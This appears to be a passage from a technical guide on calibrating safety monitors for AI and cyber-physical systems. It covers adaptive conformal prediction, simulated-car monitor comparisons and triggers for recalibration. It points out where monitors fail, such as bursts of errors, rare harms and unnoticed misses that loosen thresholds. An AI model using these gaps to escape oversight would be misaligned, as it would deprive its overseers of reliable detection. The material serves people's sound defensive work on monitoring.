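Users' requests, weather and road traffic can change even if the system and its monitor don't. Such changes are a reason to check the calibration, but they don't always make the system less safe. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) varied the physics of a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. The controller often kept the pole upright even when the movements looked very different from those in training. In a companion paper, *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) warn that flagging every unfamiliar input can lead to alarm fatigue, a known danger with medical monitors.

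Adaptive conformal prediction responds to drift by adjusting the threshold after each observed result. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced it for forecasts. Suppose a monitor forecasts how close a car will come to an obstacle. It adds a safety margin, chosen so that only a share α_t of past forecasts overstated the distance by more than that. Once the actual distance is known, err_t is 1 if the latest forecast overstated it by more than the margin, and 0 otherwise. The update rule is:

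α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

The target error rate is α, and γ is the step size. With Gibbs and Candès's values of 10% and 0.005, five forecasts might go like this:

| Forecast | α_t before | Error? | α_t after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | No | 10.05% |
| 2 | 10.05% | No | 10.10% |
| 3 | 10.10% | Yes | 9.65% |
| 4 | 9.65% | Yes | 9.20% |
| 5 | 9.20% | No | 9.25% |

A lower α_t widens the margin and produces more alarms. One error lowers α_t as much as nine correct forecasts raise it, so α_t stays level only if one forecast in ten is an error.

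The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T forecasts, α_t has changed by γ × (αT − number of errors). It can never fall below −γ, because once it is negative the margin becomes infinite and no further error is possible. Therefore:

number of errors ≤ αT + (α_1 + γ)/γ

With the values above and a starting point of 10%, this is 0.1T + 21. After 2,100 forecasts, the error rate is at most 11%, no matter how the environment has changed.

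The 21 extra errors can come at any time, even all at once. If α_t starts at 10%, the monitor can make 23 errors in a row before α_t falls below zero and the monitor begins raising alarms constantly. The bound therefore limits the average error rate over a long period but doesn't guarantee that the next forecast is right. The monitor can make frequent errors in fog and still meet the bound if its errors in clear weather are rare enough to balance them.

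In practice, the errors may be more evenly spread. Gibbs and Candès forecast share price volatility and presented four companies for which a fixed setting clearly failed. The adaptive method's error rate over two-year periods stayed within the range expected from chance, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) tests a refined version and finds error rates close to the target at nearly every value of α_t. These results are encouraging, but they don't guarantee the error rate for an individual forecast.

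The method works better for a car's forecasts than for rare harms, because the car collects results much faster. A car that makes ten forecasts a second collects 2,100 results in three and a half minutes. If a developer applied the same rule to a monitor's misses, only harmful sessions would count. If one session in 1,000 were harmful, it would take 2.1 million sessions to collect 2,100 harmful ones. After 50 harmful sessions, the bound on the miss rate would still be 52%.

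Unnoticed misses are a further problem because the rule counts them as successes and loosens the threshold. If reviewers notice only half of all misses, the rule will bring the rate of noticed misses to 10% and the true miss rate to about 20%. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) studies the method with faulty feedback of this general kind.

Developers who review a random sample can avoid this bias by taking larger steps. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) divides the step size by the chance of observing the result. If developers review a tenth of results, each observed error lowers α_t by 4.5 percentage points instead of 0.45, so the threshold moves more abruptly.

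### Plain, robust and adaptive monitors on simulated cars

Lin and colleagues compared versions of a collision monitor in two driving simulations. In the first, a small model car drove along a corridor using 21 laser distance measurements, and the researchers removed five of these or added noise to them. In the second, a race car was trained with one other vehicle on the track and then drove with up to five. Each monitor forecast the next five time steps.

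The plain version used a fixed conformal margin. The robust version used the method of Zhao and colleagues, which allows for a limited difference between calibration and operation. The adaptive version used the update rule above, and a fourth version also retrained its forecaster on runs from the new conditions. In the table, recall is the share of violations that the monitor caught, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct:

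| Test | Measure | Plain | Robust | Adaptive | Adaptive and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy measurements | Recall | 90% | 63% | 96% | 98% |
| | Precision | 79% | 87% | 61% | 79% |
| | Warning, in steps | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Missing measurements | Recall | 56% | 45% | 56% | 94% |
| | Precision | 85% | 87% | 92% | 76% |
| | Warning, in steps | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Up to five other vehicles | Recall | 90% | 77% | 97% | 98% |
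| | Precision | 67% | 71% | 54% | 59% |
| | Warning, in steps | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Adapting the margin caught more violations than the plain version in two of the three tests, but also raised more false alarms. In the third test, where measurements were missing, it caught no more than the plain version, and only retraining helped. A larger margin can compensate for slightly optimistic forecasts, but a forecaster that no longer predicts the car's movements has to be retrained on new data.

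The test with missing measurements also shows that the long-run guarantee can provide little safety. The adaptive version missed 44% of violations even though its forecast errors stayed within their theoretical bounds. Those bounds give every forecast equal weight, and most forecasts may be for moments when the car is in no danger.

The robust version's low recall is surprising, because an extra margin should make a monitor raise more alarms. With noisy measurements, it caught fewer violations than forecasts with no margin, which caught 79%. Its results also varied widely between the ten trials. The real shift was larger than the method allows for, which explains why its guarantee failed but not why it did worse than the plain version. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against robust methods in general.

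All the versions had the exact positions of the car and the obstacles, and the adaptive ones received feedback five steps later on whether each forecast had been right. A real car would have noisier feedback, and a coding agent might get none for weeks.

### When to recalibrate

Developers can often narrow down the cause of a problem by comparing alarms, reviewed runs and outside reports:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
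|---|---|---|
| Fewer true alarms, and few misses among reviewed runs | Harm has become rarer | Keep the threshold and update the expected prevalence |
| Fewer true alarms, and more misses among reviewed runs | The system now fails in ways that get low scores | Collect new failures, then recalibrate or retrain |
| More false alarms, with no change in misses | New kinds of harmless run | Add recent harmless runs to the training data, then recalibrate |
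| Misses concentrated in one group of users or one kind of weather | The calibration set lacked those conditions | Collect failures there and consider a separate threshold |
| Correct alarms that come too late | Danger develops faster, or the monitor runs more slowly | Calibrate on earlier moments or speed up the monitor |
| Misses mainly after an earlier alarm or block | The calibration runs contained no interventions | Collect runs with the monitor and fallback active |
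| An adaptive monitor that raises alarms almost constantly | The forecaster no longer fits the conditions | Retrain the forecaster |

Some changes call for recalibration before any symptom appears. Developers should list them in advance, when they have no release date to protect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a similar requirement in the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, under which developers of models with systemic risk must set out evaluation triggers before release. For a safety monitor, the list should include:

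- **A new version of the system.** This includes further training and changes to a language model's standing instructions. The developer should generate new failures with the new version, since it may no longer fail in the old scenarios.
- **New tools or permissions.** An agent that gains access to email can cause kinds of harm that were impossible when the developer collected the calibration set.
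- **A new group of users or a new place of operation.** Real harmless runs will quickly show whether the false-alarm rate still holds, but the miss rate needs failures from the new setting.
- **A change to the monitor.** A new model, prompt, sensor or input changes the scores, so the old threshold no longer has the same meaning. A new fallback can change the runs even if the scores stay the same.
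- **A confirmed miss of a new kind.** A single one shows that the calibration set left something out, even if the overall miss rate is still within its limit.
- **A failed running test.** The developer should fix the limit in advance, such as a wealth of 20 in the betting test, and recalibrate when the test reaches it.
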